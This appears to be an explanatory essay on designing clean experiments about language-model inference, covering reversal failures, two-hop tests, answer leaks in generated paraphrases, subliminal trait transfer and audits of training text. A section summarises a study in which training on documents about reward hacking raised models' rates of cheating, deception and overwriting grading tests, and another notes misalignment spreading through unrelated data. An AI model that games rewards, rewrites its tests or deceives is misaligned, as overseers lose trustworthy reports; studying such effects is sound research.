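In two-hop experiments, the order of the names can determine whether the test is possible. In Experiment 1c, Berglund and colleagues used a prompt that named only the company that made a chatbot. To answer as Latent AI's chatbot, the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". The sentence about the company puts the alias, "Latent AI", before "Pangolin", so the model can go from Latent AI to Pangolin and then to German without reversing either fact. With paraphrases, it partly succeeded.

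If the sentence had been "Pangolin is the work of Latent AI", the model would have had to reverse it before combining it with other facts. A failure might then have been due to the reversal curse, so it would have been weak evidence about whether the model could combine facts. The risk is real, since two of the researchers, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, discovered the reversal curse while working on this study.

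The same reasoning applies to the Orla Venn example. The question "Where is the company that Orla Venn founded based?" uses each premise in its original direction, from founder to company and from company to city. The question "Who founded the company based in Kesh?" uses both premises in reverse. An experimenter who asks the second question only to test whether a model can combine facts should include reversed paraphrases of each premise, such as "Kesh is home to Tarrow Labs". If the paraphrase generator were told never to change the order of the names, the model would fail because it hadn't learned the premises in reverse, even if it could combine facts.

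### When the reversed sentence is wrong

Swapping the two names in a fact doesn't always produce a valid statement, because the relation may have to change too. Jeon and colleagues write a fact as A R B, where R is the relation, and its inverse as B R⁻¹ A. For example, the inverse of "is larger than" is "is smaller than". Similarly, if gruds are a type of abmes, it follows that abmes include gruds, but not that abmes are a type of gruds.

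Some relations have no exact inverse in everyday words. "A is the father of B" implies that B is A's child, but B is A's son only if B is male. Zhu and colleagues could treat father and son as inverses because they had made up the families. If a generator does the same with a premise about a real or more loosely described family, it adds B's sex, which the premise doesn't state.

This kind of mistake can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a generator rewords "femp are more dangerous than glon" as "glon are more dangerous than femp", swapping the names without changing "more" to "less". The result is false and matches the wrong option in the test that Lampinen and colleagues used. A model that learns it will choose that option, and the experimenter may conclude that the model can't reverse a comparison when it has only repeated the false statement in its training data.

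Even a valid inverse may not have a single answer. Berglund and colleagues gave each invented celebrity a description meant to fit only that person, so "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?" has one correct reply. Real parents may have several children, so when they asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities and their parents, they asked each question ten times and counted one correct reply as a success. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. "Which company is based in Kesh?" has the same problem. Unless the experimenter has decided that Kesh has only one company, a model that names a different one hasn't necessarily failed.

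## Paraphrases that combine facts or state the conclusion

A paraphrase can reveal a two-hop answer while keeping every name in its original order. "Orla Venn's company is based in Kesh" would pass a check for reversals, because the founder still comes before the city. But it answers the planned test question, "Where is the company that Orla Venn founded based?"

Many paraphrases combine the two premises less explicitly than that, and how much they leak depends largely on which names the model has seen before it predicts "Kesh".

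| Leak | Training text | Names before "Kesh" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs. Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh. | Orla Venn, Tarrow Labs |
| Joined sentence | Orla Venn's company, Tarrow Labs, is based in Kesh. | Orla Venn, Tarrow Labs |
| Bare conclusion | Orla Venn's company is based in Kesh. | Orla Venn |

A shared document contains only the premises, word for word. A joined sentence states the held-out inference and names the bridge entity that links the premises. A bare conclusion states the inference without the bridge entity, which the test question also omits.

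A simplified account of training suggests why this matters. Let the model's score for "Kesh" be a + b, where a is what "Orla Venn" contributes and b is what "Tarrow Labs" contributes. If p is the probability of "Kesh", the derivative of the loss with respect to the contribution of each name in the sentence is p − 1. The test question contains only "Orla Venn", so a model that answers it without going through the company relies on a. A bare conclusion names only Orla Venn, so it trains a alone. A joined sentence names both and trains a and b together, so each ends up with about half of the score. But if the model has already learned from other text that Tarrow Labs is in Kesh, b is large and p is close to 1, so a hardly grows.

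By this reasoning, a paraphrase that combines facts, such as "Orla Venn, founder of the Kesh company Tarrow Labs", is as bad as one that states only the conclusion, because "Kesh" comes before the company's name.

### What the generator can see

A generator can combine only the facts it has access to. Lampinen and colleagues wrote three prompts that give the generator different amounts of text, and the amount determines which leaks are possible.

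Their sentence-level prompt asks for what follows "from each sentence on its own" and gives "zax are shorter than trillips" as a sample answer. A generator that receives only "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs" may reverse the order of the names, but it could mention the city, Kesh, only by guessing.

In the document-level prompt, Lampinen and colleagues give the generator a whole article and tell it that "combining sentences can often yield new logical inferences". If the article contains both premises, the generator can join them or state the conclusion.

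The corpus-level prompt contains the entire training set and one target document, and the generator must "state all consequences as explicitly as possible". Keeping the premises in separate documents no longer prevents the generator from combining them, because they are all in its prompt.

An experimenter can create the same conditions by accident. Suppose she pastes a full fact sheet about Orla Venn into every request to keep the paraphrases consistent. Even if she asks only for rewordings of the first premise, the generator can add "the Kesh company" from the sheet. Sending one premise per request is safer for a two-hop test.

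To leak a conclusion, the generator also has to be able to infer it. In the hardest test Lampinen and colleagues built, the training text gave only one fact about a category, which was the larger category it belongs to, and the questions covered everything that follows from that fact. Putting the training documents in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt barely improved its answers. A generator that can't work out a conclusion from its prompt can't reliably write it into the training data, and this test stayed difficult after augmentation. A stronger generator might well leak more from the same prompt.

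When Lampinen and colleagues compared the three prompts on their nonsense-word articles, each one improved on plain fine-tuning. The corpus-level prompt was generally the best, but not by a large margin, and the ranking varied with the kind of test. This suggests that leaked conclusions explain only part of the improvement. A generator that works on one sentence at a time can't combine facts from two sentences, so its rewordings must have helped in some other way, perhaps because the model learned the premises more thoroughly.

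### Premises in the same document

In their main experiment, Balesni and colleagues kept facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" in separate documents. They used 30 wordings of each question and answer, for a total of 68,580 training pairs, but performance on two-hop questions stayed at chance when the model answered without writing out intermediate steps.

Balesni and colleagues also compared the loss of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the correct cities with their loss on the same cities shuffled among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models had not developed even a slight preference for the right city.

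Balesni and colleagues then tried to fix the problem inside Llama 3 8B. A model processes text through a series of layers, so it can look up Russ's spouse and then the spouse's birthplace only if the first fact is available in an earlier layer than the second. If facts had ended up in random layers, about half the chains would have been in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. They enforced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the middle ones. In another attempt, they added a loss term that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity internally. Neither change raised accuracy above chance.

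Putting the two facts of each chain in the same training document worked in this experiment, where two deliberate interventions had not. The paper shows the accuracy for three training runs of Llama 3 8B in a chart and describes it in the text only as "non-zero". Any generator or formatting script could make the same change by accident.

They also placed other text between the two facts. Details about the same people, such as Russ's height and his love of bouldering, made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance, although the loss was still lower than for random answers. This should somewhat reassure experimenters whose training software packs unrelated short documents together. Two premises far apart in a packed example probably leak little, though accuracy alone may not reveal the leak.

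Balesni and colleagues count the same-document result as a success at latent reasoning (reasoning without written steps). But they suspect that training taught the model to predict the city directly from the first person. If so, the model didn't need the spouse to answer, and the result is closer to recall. It isn't possible to tell from their data which happened, so an experimenter who wants to claim that a model combined two facts should keep those facts in separate documents.

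The syllogisms that Lampinen and colleagues used have the same weakness. Each of the 69 training examples contained both premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test was whether the model preferred "All troff are yomp" to other statements about the two groups. With plain fine-tuning, the model did somewhat better than chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that for some forms of syllogism, the model may have learned only which words tend to go together.

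### Naming the bridge or leaving it out

Karmim, Martí and colleagues give the clearest comparison of joined sentences with bare conclusions in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They invented 100,000 people in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies and gave each person one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own group.

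They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch. Every person had five reworded and shuffled biographies, but only the first group, which I will call the exposed people, also appeared in text that combined facts about two people. Karmim and colleagues tried nine formats for this additional text, some using sentences and some using RDF, a notation that writes facts as triples of entity, relation and value. One format added only single facts in RDF. The others included joined statements ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"), bare conclusions ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"), or both.

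Fine-tuning then used questions about three quarters of the exposed people. The table gives two-hop accuracy for the remaining exposed people and the unexposed group.

| Text added about exposed people | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Joined sentences | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bare conclusions in sentences | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Both, in sentences | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Joined statements in RDF | 0.02 | 0.02 |
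| Bare conclusions in RDF | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Both, in sentences and RDF | 0.76 | 0.01 |

Joined statements alone did not raise accuracy, even though they contained the answer. Bare conclusions raised it from 1% to between 54% and 71%. A second model with a Llama-style architecture reached 2% with joined statements and 69% with bare conclusions.

Karmim and colleagues argue that joined statements become useful when they accompany bare conclusions, but the evidence is mixed. Adding joined statements to bare conclusions raised GPT-2's accuracy from 54% to 68% but lowered the Llama-style model's from 69% to 58%. In RDF, it slightly lowered both models' accuracy.

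The exposed people in the test are "held out" only from the fine-tuning questions. The earlier training text covered them, and a sentence like "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" directly answers the question of where his friend was born. The question therefore tests whether the model can extract a leaked conclusion rather than infer it. Such a leak can raise a score to 76% when the model otherwise performs at chance.

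Other results in the paper support this reading. Accuracy on three-hop questions, for which the text never stated the answer, stayed at 1 to 2% in every condition. In a breakdown for the condition that reached 76%, the model correctly named a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time. It therefore answered questions about the friend or enemy more often than it could say who that was, which would be odd if it had to identify them first. (The size of this gap is uncertain, because the breakdown doesn't fit well with the 99% accuracy on single facts that the paper reports for the same condition.)

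Karmim and colleagues similarly conclude that the added text teaches the model associations about particular people, not a general ability to combine facts. Their main evidence is the unexposed group. With bare conclusions in RDF, the Llama-style model answered 99% of single-fact questions about these people but only 1% of two-hop questions, so forgetting the premises doesn't fully explain the failure. Forgetting may have contributed in GPT-2, whose accuracy on single facts about this group fell as low as 37%, since the added text left less room for biographies.

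Joined sentences had no effect here, although sharing a document helped in the experiment by Balesni and colleagues. Both experiments put the person, the bridge and the answer in the same order. The simplified model provides a possible explanation. In the same-document experiment, Russ's name was always in the context when the model learned where Hay was born, so his name could gain part of the association with the city. In the GPT-2 experiment, the model had already learned Delia Crane's birthplace from her own biographies, which didn't mention Marcus Halloway. Her name was then enough to predict "Ashford" in the joined sentence, so training on that sentence would do little to associate his name with the city. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the models also differed greatly in size and earlier training.

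If the explanation is right, a joined sentence is riskiest when the second premise rarely appears by itself. For an experimenter who has three hundred separate rewordings of "Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh", an occasional "Orla Venn's company, Tarrow Labs, is based in Kesh" is less risky than an occasional "Orla Venn's company is based in Kesh". She should still remove both, because both state the answer and a single study of small models is weak evidence for leaving either in the data.

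In every condition with combined text, that text made up 70% of each training batch. If a generator states the bare conclusion in only one of three hundred paraphrases, the proportion is far smaller, and these results don't show how much that would raise the score.

### Adding inferences on purpose

Many researchers want their generators to write paraphrases that combine facts or state conclusions. They aim to teach a model the contents of some documents, and a model trained on a fact and its consequences is more useful than one trained on the fact alone.

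*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) introduced EntiGraph, which combines facts systematically. A language model first lists the important entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. It then receives the document again with two or three of these entities and writes about how they are related. A document with 20 entities yields 190 pairs and 1,140 triplets.

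For a document about Orla Venn, Tarrow Labs and Kesh, the method produces three pairs, including Orla Venn and Kesh. The document connects these two only through Tarrow Labs, so a request to describe their relationship is in effect a request for the held-out inference. This applies to every two-hop chain within a document if the first step lists the entities at both ends. Chains across documents are safer because each request includes only one document.

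Yang and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to turn 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens) into 455 million tokens of new text. They trained Llama 3 8B on this text and asked it questions about the books. Training improved the model's answers 80% as much as having the books available while answering. Ordinary rephrasing scaled poorly by comparison, which they attribute to its lack of diversity.

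*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which a model reads a document, proposes study strategies suited to it, and applies each one to write new training text. The strategies include paraphrasing, linking facts to related knowledge, and reasoning by analogy. For each method compared, Llama 3.1 8B trained on about four billion words and then answered 3,449 obscure questions based on Wikipedia. It scored 16% after repeated training on the original articles, 26% with paraphrases, 48% with generated questions and answers, and 66% with the best version of Active Reading. The 66% matched its score when the relevant articles were in its prompt.

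In that version, Lin and colleagues specified the type of upcoming test in the generator's prompt and had it produce possible questions before choosing its strategies. This is reasonable for preparing a model for trivia, but in an inference experiment it would steer the generator towards the sentences that the experimenter needs to keep out.

For 100 of the questions, Lin and colleagues also used a larger model to check whether each generated passage contained enough information to answer the question. With 75 passages per source document, most of these questions were answerable whichever method had generated the text. The generated questions and answers covered the most, yet the model learned less from them than from the Active Reading text. So a model won't necessarily learn an answer that appears in its training text. In an inference test, though, coverage that high would make it almost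 impossible to tell whether the model had inferred a correct answer or learned it directly from the text.

SPA, a method from Tang and colleagues, uses seven prompts, including one for "a list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content". When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on each prompt's output separately, with the same number of tokens, this prompt gave the highest accuracy of any single prompt. The model correctly answered 85.5% of questions about Wikipedia passages, compared with 79.0% for the weakest prompt and 87.7% for all seven together.

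Tang and colleagues also tested SPA on questions that require information from several news articles. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 86.6%, slightly more than with EntiGraph or Active Reading, and they conclude that the method extends to multi-hop reasoning. The implications prompt is less likely to leak answers here than it might seem, because the generator saw only one article at a time and couldn't combine facts from different articles. But Qwen's 60.9%, like Llama 3 8B's 73%, was its accuracy before it had seen any of the articles, so much of it must come from guessing or older knowledge. The improvement could also come from better recall of the individual articles, so it is weak evidence that training improved the model's ability to combine them.

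Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, added inferences for a different reason. They hoped to make a model learn to combine facts by itself. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a model has memorised its training data. Earlier work had linked it to the ratio

φ = number of inferred facts / number of single facts,

with a value of about 3.6 needed for slow progress. In a standard collection of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia, φ was only about 0.5. Abramov and colleagues used a language model to add facts and questions until it reached 8 for questions that compare two things and 6.25 for questions that chain two or more facts. They then trained a GPT-2-style model for up to 300,000 steps.

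Some of their test questions combined facts that the model had already seen in other combinations. The more novel questions used facts that had appeared in training only on their own.

| Question type | Facts seen in other combinations | Facts seen only on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two things | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Chaining facts | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The comparison result shows that added inferences can teach a model something general. After enough examples, the model could answer whether two places were in the same country even if neither had appeared in a training comparison. It scored 96% on these yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%. Abramov and colleagues also report that false additions could help, which suggests that the model was learning a pattern rather than only storing answers.

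Chaining didn't carry over in this way. A likely reason is that a comparison needs two lookups that can happen side by side, whereas in a chain the second lookup needs the result of the first. The fall from 93% to 7% resembles the difference between exposed and unexposed people in the GPT-2 experiment, but there the added text included the test answers. Here the tested combinations were absent from training, and the model still did well as long as their component facts had appeared in other combinations.

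Deleting every sentence that states the tested conclusion may therefore not be enough. Suppose the premises also include the year Tarrow Labs was founded, and the generator writes "Orla Venn's company dates from 1998". This doesn't mention Kesh, but it gives the model practice in getting from "Orla Venn's company" to facts about Tarrow Labs. If the model then correctly answers "Kesh", it has shown that it can apply a practised first step to a new second one, which is a narrower ability than combining two facts it has only seen apart.

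### Information the documents already contained

The usual defence of these methods is that the added sentences contain nothing new. If D is the original documents, G the text a generator writes from them, and A the answer to a question about an invented world, then

I(A; G) ≤ I(A; D),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. This holds as long as the generator has no other source of information about that world. When A follows logically from D, the documents already settle it, and the generator only writes it down.

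Lampinen and colleagues accept this and argue that writing it down is still valuable. They cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's idea of "learning by thinking", in which a person or machine learns by working through information it already has. Computation can make that information easier to use, even though it can't create more. A model trained on "Orla Venn's company is based in Kesh" can give the city immediately, while one trained only on the premises may need to write out the steps. Yang and colleagues similarly describe EntiGraph as a way to "rearrange" knowledge.

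This defence is convincing if the goal is for a model to know a set of documents. It doesn't help if the goal is to find out whether the model can infer, because the generator made the inferences before training, with the premises in its prompt. A gain from the added text shows that the model learned what the generator wrote. It may show nothing about facts the generator didn't cover, just as augmentation stopped helping with strict reversals on facts that nobody had reworded.

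Added inferences have limits even as a way of teaching. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports, Active Reading raised accuracy to 27%, while the model without this training scored 44% when given the right passages in its prompt. On questions that only required finding a fact, the scores were 66% and 85%, which is proportionally closer, though the gap in percentage points is about the same. Lin and colleagues conclude that when a question needs further reasoning, models still do better with the documents in the prompt than from memory.

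It also matters which model made the inferences. In the main EntiGraph experiment, GPT-4-Turbo inferred the relationships and Llama 3 8B learned them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of that work, treats it as a separate question whether a model can improve this way without an external teacher. For Active Reading, Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own study material, so it was able to draw any conclusions the material contained. But it drew them with the document in its prompt, which is easier than what a two-hop test is meant to measure.

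## Paraphrases that demonstrate a behaviour or carry the generator's traits

Some experiments test whether a model does what it has read about, not whether it can state a conclusion. When Berglund and colleagues prompted GPT-3 as Pangolin, for example, it had to reply in German. In a test like this, the leak to worry about is a demonstration:

"Ask Pangolin, the German AI assistant, about the weather and it says 'Es ist sonnig'."

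A generator asked for three hundred rewordings could easily write one like this. But training on it gives the model practice in producing German after Pangolin's name, so a German reply in the test no longer shows that the description alone was enough.

### How the chatbot study kept demonstrations out

The prompt that Berglund and colleagues gave ChatGPT did little to prevent demonstrations. They asked only for variety and for every sentence to mention certain phrases, such as "German" or "AI assistant". They didn't forbid examples of the task or ask ChatGPT to preserve the meaning, and some of the rewordings added information.

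The filter checked each line separately for those phrases. It removed rewordings that had lost the fact, and it would have removed some demonstrations by chance. If ChatGPT had written a short dialogue with Pangolin's reply on its own line, the filter would have dropped that line because the reply would have been in German but not contained the word "German". But the sentence about the weather would have passed because it contains both "German" and "AI assistant".

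The manual check for demonstrations was the main protection. One person can read 3,000 short descriptions in about a day, and a German reply in an English sentence is easy to spot. Demonstrations of other tasks are harder to spot. Albatross answers questions incorrectly, so a demonstration of its task is just a false statement. Narwhal gives the sentiment of a text, so a sentence saying that Narwhal calls a glowing review positive both describes the task and performs it.

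For Quokka, the check couldn't work at all, because any faithful rewording of its description contains the complete correct output.

### The chatbot's name and the task's key words

Hundreds of paraphrases can make the test easier than it looks, even if none of them demonstrates the behaviour. If every sentence about Pangolin has to include "German", the training data pairs the two words about three hundred times, and the model may learn little more than that they tend to occur together.

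Suppose the model, prompted as Aardvark, receives the input "Australia" and writes "The calling code is +61". Once it has written "calling code", it can finish the sentence using only its older knowledge. It has recalled a phrase associated with Aardvark and then followed it much as it would follow an instruction in the prompt. This still requires some generalisation, since the text about Aardvark contained no questions and answers. But it requires less than going straight from the description to the behaviour, and it is less worrying for safety because a person reading the output can see the key words.

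Berglund and colleagues partly guarded against this. They read ten outputs per task and found no case in which the model recited a description before answering. But their scoring for Aardvark accepted any output containing the right number, so "The calling code is +61" would have counted as correct, and someone checking the outputs might not have classed it as a recitation. The demonstrations for three other chatbots may also have encouraged the habit, because in them a chatbot wrote a thought such as "I am Oryx, so I must respond in French" before replying "Bien".

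Accuracy was about half as high in later reruns that accepted only bare answers, such as "+61". Adding a few bare answers to the prompt as examples brought accuracy back up. So, at least on these tasks, the model probably needed only to see the expected format and could do without the key words.

One way to separate association from inference is therefore to score strictly and include format examples, and another is to choose tasks that no familiar phrase describes. GPT-3's general training text already covered calling codes and antonyms before the model was trained on text about Aardvark and Raccoon. Berglund and colleagues say that tasks without examples in the general training text would be a tougher test. For example, a chatbot that replies with the second-longest word in the question would be harder to imitate by association with a stock phrase.

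An experimenter can also keep the prompt's words and the key word in separate documents. In the two-hop version of the chatbot study, no document that contained the company's name mentioned the task. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models still replied in German to most of the test inputs, though scores on the other tasks were close to zero. The German replies are good evidence against a direct link between the prompt's words and "German". A chain of two associations, from the company to Pangolin and from Pangolin to German, could produce the same replies, but it is then hard to say how association differs from inference.

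The cleanest comparison is with a second model trained on the opposite claim, using the same key words. In three hundred versions of "Pangolin never answers in German", "Pangolin" and "German" appear together just as often as in the first model's training data. Both models should reply in German if association explains the behaviour, but only the first should if the models use what the sentences claim.

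### Documents about reward hacking

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran a far larger comparison of this kind in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They studied reward hacking, meaning actions that earn a model a high reward while violating the intent of the request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents about an imaginary world. In one set, Claude always hacks its reward when it gets the chance, and in the other it never does. Both sets discussed the behaviour in general terms without showing Claude doing it. Hu and colleagues found that terms related to AI and reward hacking were similarly frequent in both.

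They continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that encouraged minor cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. The example answers in the prompt were all harmless, so the prompt didn't demonstrate reward hacking either.

| Model | Before | After "always hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
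| XL, the largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Key words alone can't easily explain why the hacking rate rose after the "always" documents and fell after the "never" documents. There were exceptions among the smaller models. The L model didn't hack more after the "always" documents, and Hu and colleagues couldn't identify why. The S model, which often failed to stay on task, didn't hack less after the "never" documents.

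A second measurement looks more like association. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and a classifier checked it for signs that they were trying to maximise reward. In the XL model, the rate of these signs rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the "always" documents. It also rose to 2.2% after the "never" documents, which discussed reward at length too, even though that model cheated less. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the "never" documents said that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

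The "always" set was larger than the other set and contained three extra facts that tied reward seeking to reward hacking. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, so the difference in size probably mattered little, but the extra facts may have contributed.

Further training of the kind that turns a pretrained model into an assistant weakened the effects. It removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, which were deception and overwriting the tests that graded the model's code. Smaller differences in reward hacking and in flattering the user's political views sometimes remained.

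Hu and colleagues name the volume of text as a key limitation. The "never" set had 92.3 million tokens and the "always" set 149.9 million, and training made three passes over each. They used this much text to get a clear signal, and they suggest that future work use smaller or more realistic sets. The volume also makes it impractical to check for leaks by hand, as the chatbot study did. One person reading full-time at an ordinary speed would need more than two years to get through the smaller set.

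Large volumes of synthetic documents are still common. *Social Priors* (2026) describes fine-tuning on such documents as a standard way to give research models chosen beliefs, and *AuditBench* (2026) used 40,000 documents to teach each behaviour.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an automated rewriting pass that keeps demonstrations out of descriptive documents without anyone having to read them all. The documents were about a special training mode in which an assistant misbehaves, and were meant to make models less misaligned after later training on risky advice. Descriptions alone had some effect, but text that showed the behaviour worked consistently better. If that holds elsewhere, a few demonstrations among thousands of descriptions could affect the result more than their number suggests.

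### Traits that faithful paraphrases can carry

A generator can also pass on a trait to a model through text that neither demonstrates nor mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model trained on number sequences came to prefer owls if the model that generated the sequences preferred owls.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether paraphrases can do the same. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, for example about how microscopes magnify small objects. The generator, GPT-4.1 nano, then reworded them. The researchers used its system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every request, to tell it that it loved dolphins and thought about them all the time. In the request itself, they asked for a faithful paraphrase and added, "You are a lens, not a filter".

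Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1 and kept only those that scored above 0.95. (A second judge later rejected about 2% of these.) They also deleted any paraphrase with a word from a long list that included "ocean", "swim" and "fin". They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 200 times each.

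The control was another student, trained on paraphrases of the same sentences that GPT-4.1 nano wrote without the system prompt. These paraphrases went through the same filtering. The table shows how often the students named each animal.

| Animal | No fine-tuning | Neutral generator | Generator told to love the animal | Difference between generators, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 |
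| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 |

The control matters most for eagles, because training on neutral paraphrases raised the preference for eagles by about five points. A comparison with the untrained model would therefore have overstated the generator's influence by half.

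Only dolphins and eagles showed a strong effect, and they were already the two animals that GPT-4.1 nano named most often. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a different paraphrasing instruction, generators told to love dogs or flies had no significant effect. The neutral generator also isn't an ideal control, because it had no system prompt. A generator told to love a different animal would be a closer match, and would show whether talk of loving animals in general pushes the student towards its existing favourites. That is a reasonable worry, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the intended one.

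Reading the paraphrases would not have revealed the problem. Gisler and colleagues also had the generator with a preference for dolphins reword sentences that insulted them, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies", and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Paraphrases of the same sentences from a neutral generator made no significant difference.

### Same model, fragile effect

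Gisler and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano as both generator and student throughout, so their result may not extend to other pairings. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reproduced the transfer through paraphrases with Llama 3.1 8B and a preference for tigers, so the effect isn't limited to one model. But they too used a single model as both generator and student.

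Their explanation suggests why this matters. Let h(x) be the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt x. The system prompt shifts them, on average, by

v = mean of [h(x with the preference) − h(x with a neutral system prompt)].

Adding v to the untrained model's internal numbers largely reproduces the preference without any system prompt, and a student trained on the generator's text acquires a similar shift. The shift affects which words or digits the generator chooses, in ways unrelated to the animal's meaning. These side effects depend on how a particular model represents things, so a different model learns little from them.

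The effect is also easy to disrupt. Blank and colleagues found that, on number sequences, it disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In both studies, the effect appeared only with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning service, so it is unclear whether the dolphin result depends on low-rank adaptation.

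Nief and colleagues found that, even with low-rank adaptation, the transfer usually faded if the test used a different system prompt from training. One student named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt it had trained on and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues report that mixing data from several generators also mostly suppresses the transfer.

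### Dispositions and facts

The risk is greatest when an experiment tests a preference or disposition and the same model writes the text and trains on it. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether training a model on documents that say Claude never hacks its reward makes the model hack less. To keep the documents consistent, she describes this honest Claude in the generator's system prompt, which also makes the generator more honest. A student that is a copy of the generator might then become more honest through the documents' wording, even if it learned nothing from their claims. Removing demonstrations of honesty from the documents wouldn't prevent this. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment, as well as a preference for an animal, can spread through unrelated data.

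Traits carried over from the generator are a less likely explanation for the results of the two behaviour studies. ChatGPT wrote the chatbot descriptions, but the trained models were GPT-3 and LLaMA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the documents about reward hacking, and Hu and colleagues trained a Haiku model and an internal series of models.

None of these experiments shows that a specific fact can leak in the same way. GPT-4.1 nano already named dolphins about a third of the time, so the paraphrases only had to strengthen an existing preference. "Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh" connects two invented names the student has never seen, and a general internal shift is unlikely to pick out Kesh from other cities. Blank and colleagues found that even some ordinary preferences don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding v to the untrained model produced no preference, and students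 trained on the generator's numbers didn't acquire one. In a two-hop test about Orla Venn, a phrase like "the Kesh company" is a much more plausible leak than the generator's style.

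## Auditing the training text for leaks

A phrase like "the Kesh company" is easy to find if the experimenter knows to look for it. First, she can list the names in each test question, the answer, and any order of names that the training text must avoid. She also needs a record of which premise each rewording restates and what input the generator was given. A program can then run the simple checks in seconds, leaving fewer leaks for the more demanding checks to find.

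### Searching for the answer

The easiest check is to search the text for the answers. The search can't cover the whole training set, because "Kesh" has to appear in the rewordings of "Tarrow Labs is based in Kesh". But it shouldn't appear in any rewording of "Orla Venn founded Tarrow Labs", so searching those rewordings will flag "Orla Venn, founder of the Kesh company Tarrow Labs". The search will miss "Orla Venn's company is based in Kesh" if the generator wrote that sentence as a rewording of the premise about Kesh.

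Audits of large training sets usually search for a longer string, such as a run of words from a test question. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports an audit of web text that language models had rephrased. The audit flagged every document that shared ten consecutive words with a test item, which in the worst case was 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents, or 0.057%. A rate this low doesn't rule out leaks in a fact-learning experiment, because a test question may be too short for the search to match. "Where is the company that Orla Venn founded based?" has only nine words.

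In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a string search can miss. They had a language model reword the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and try again whenever a search for shared words still matched a reworded question to the original. Training on these rewordings raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's MMLU score from 54.8% to 85.9%.

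### Checking the names

For a reversal test, a program can search every training example for the two names and flag any in which the company's first mention comes before the founder's. This catches passives, possessives and opening phrases, but it misses "Tarrow was founded by Orla Venn" because that sentence doesn't use the company's full name. Every rewording of the premise should contain both names, so the program should also set aside any text in which it finds only one.

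A two-hop test needs a different rule: "Orla Venn" and "Kesh" must never appear in the same training example. This catches sentences that join the two facts and sentences that state only the conclusion. It also catches documents that put the two premises side by side, the arrangement that raised two-hop accuracy above zero in experiments by Balesni and colleagues.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to real facts. One of their questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because it has often seen her name near the country's. They kept a question only if no document contained both an alias of its starting name and an alias of the answer. They couldn't see most models' training data, so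 they searched 4.8 billion public documents. This left 7,232 of roughly 100,000 candidate questions. The best models still answered more than 80% of these correctly without writing out intermediate steps when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year.

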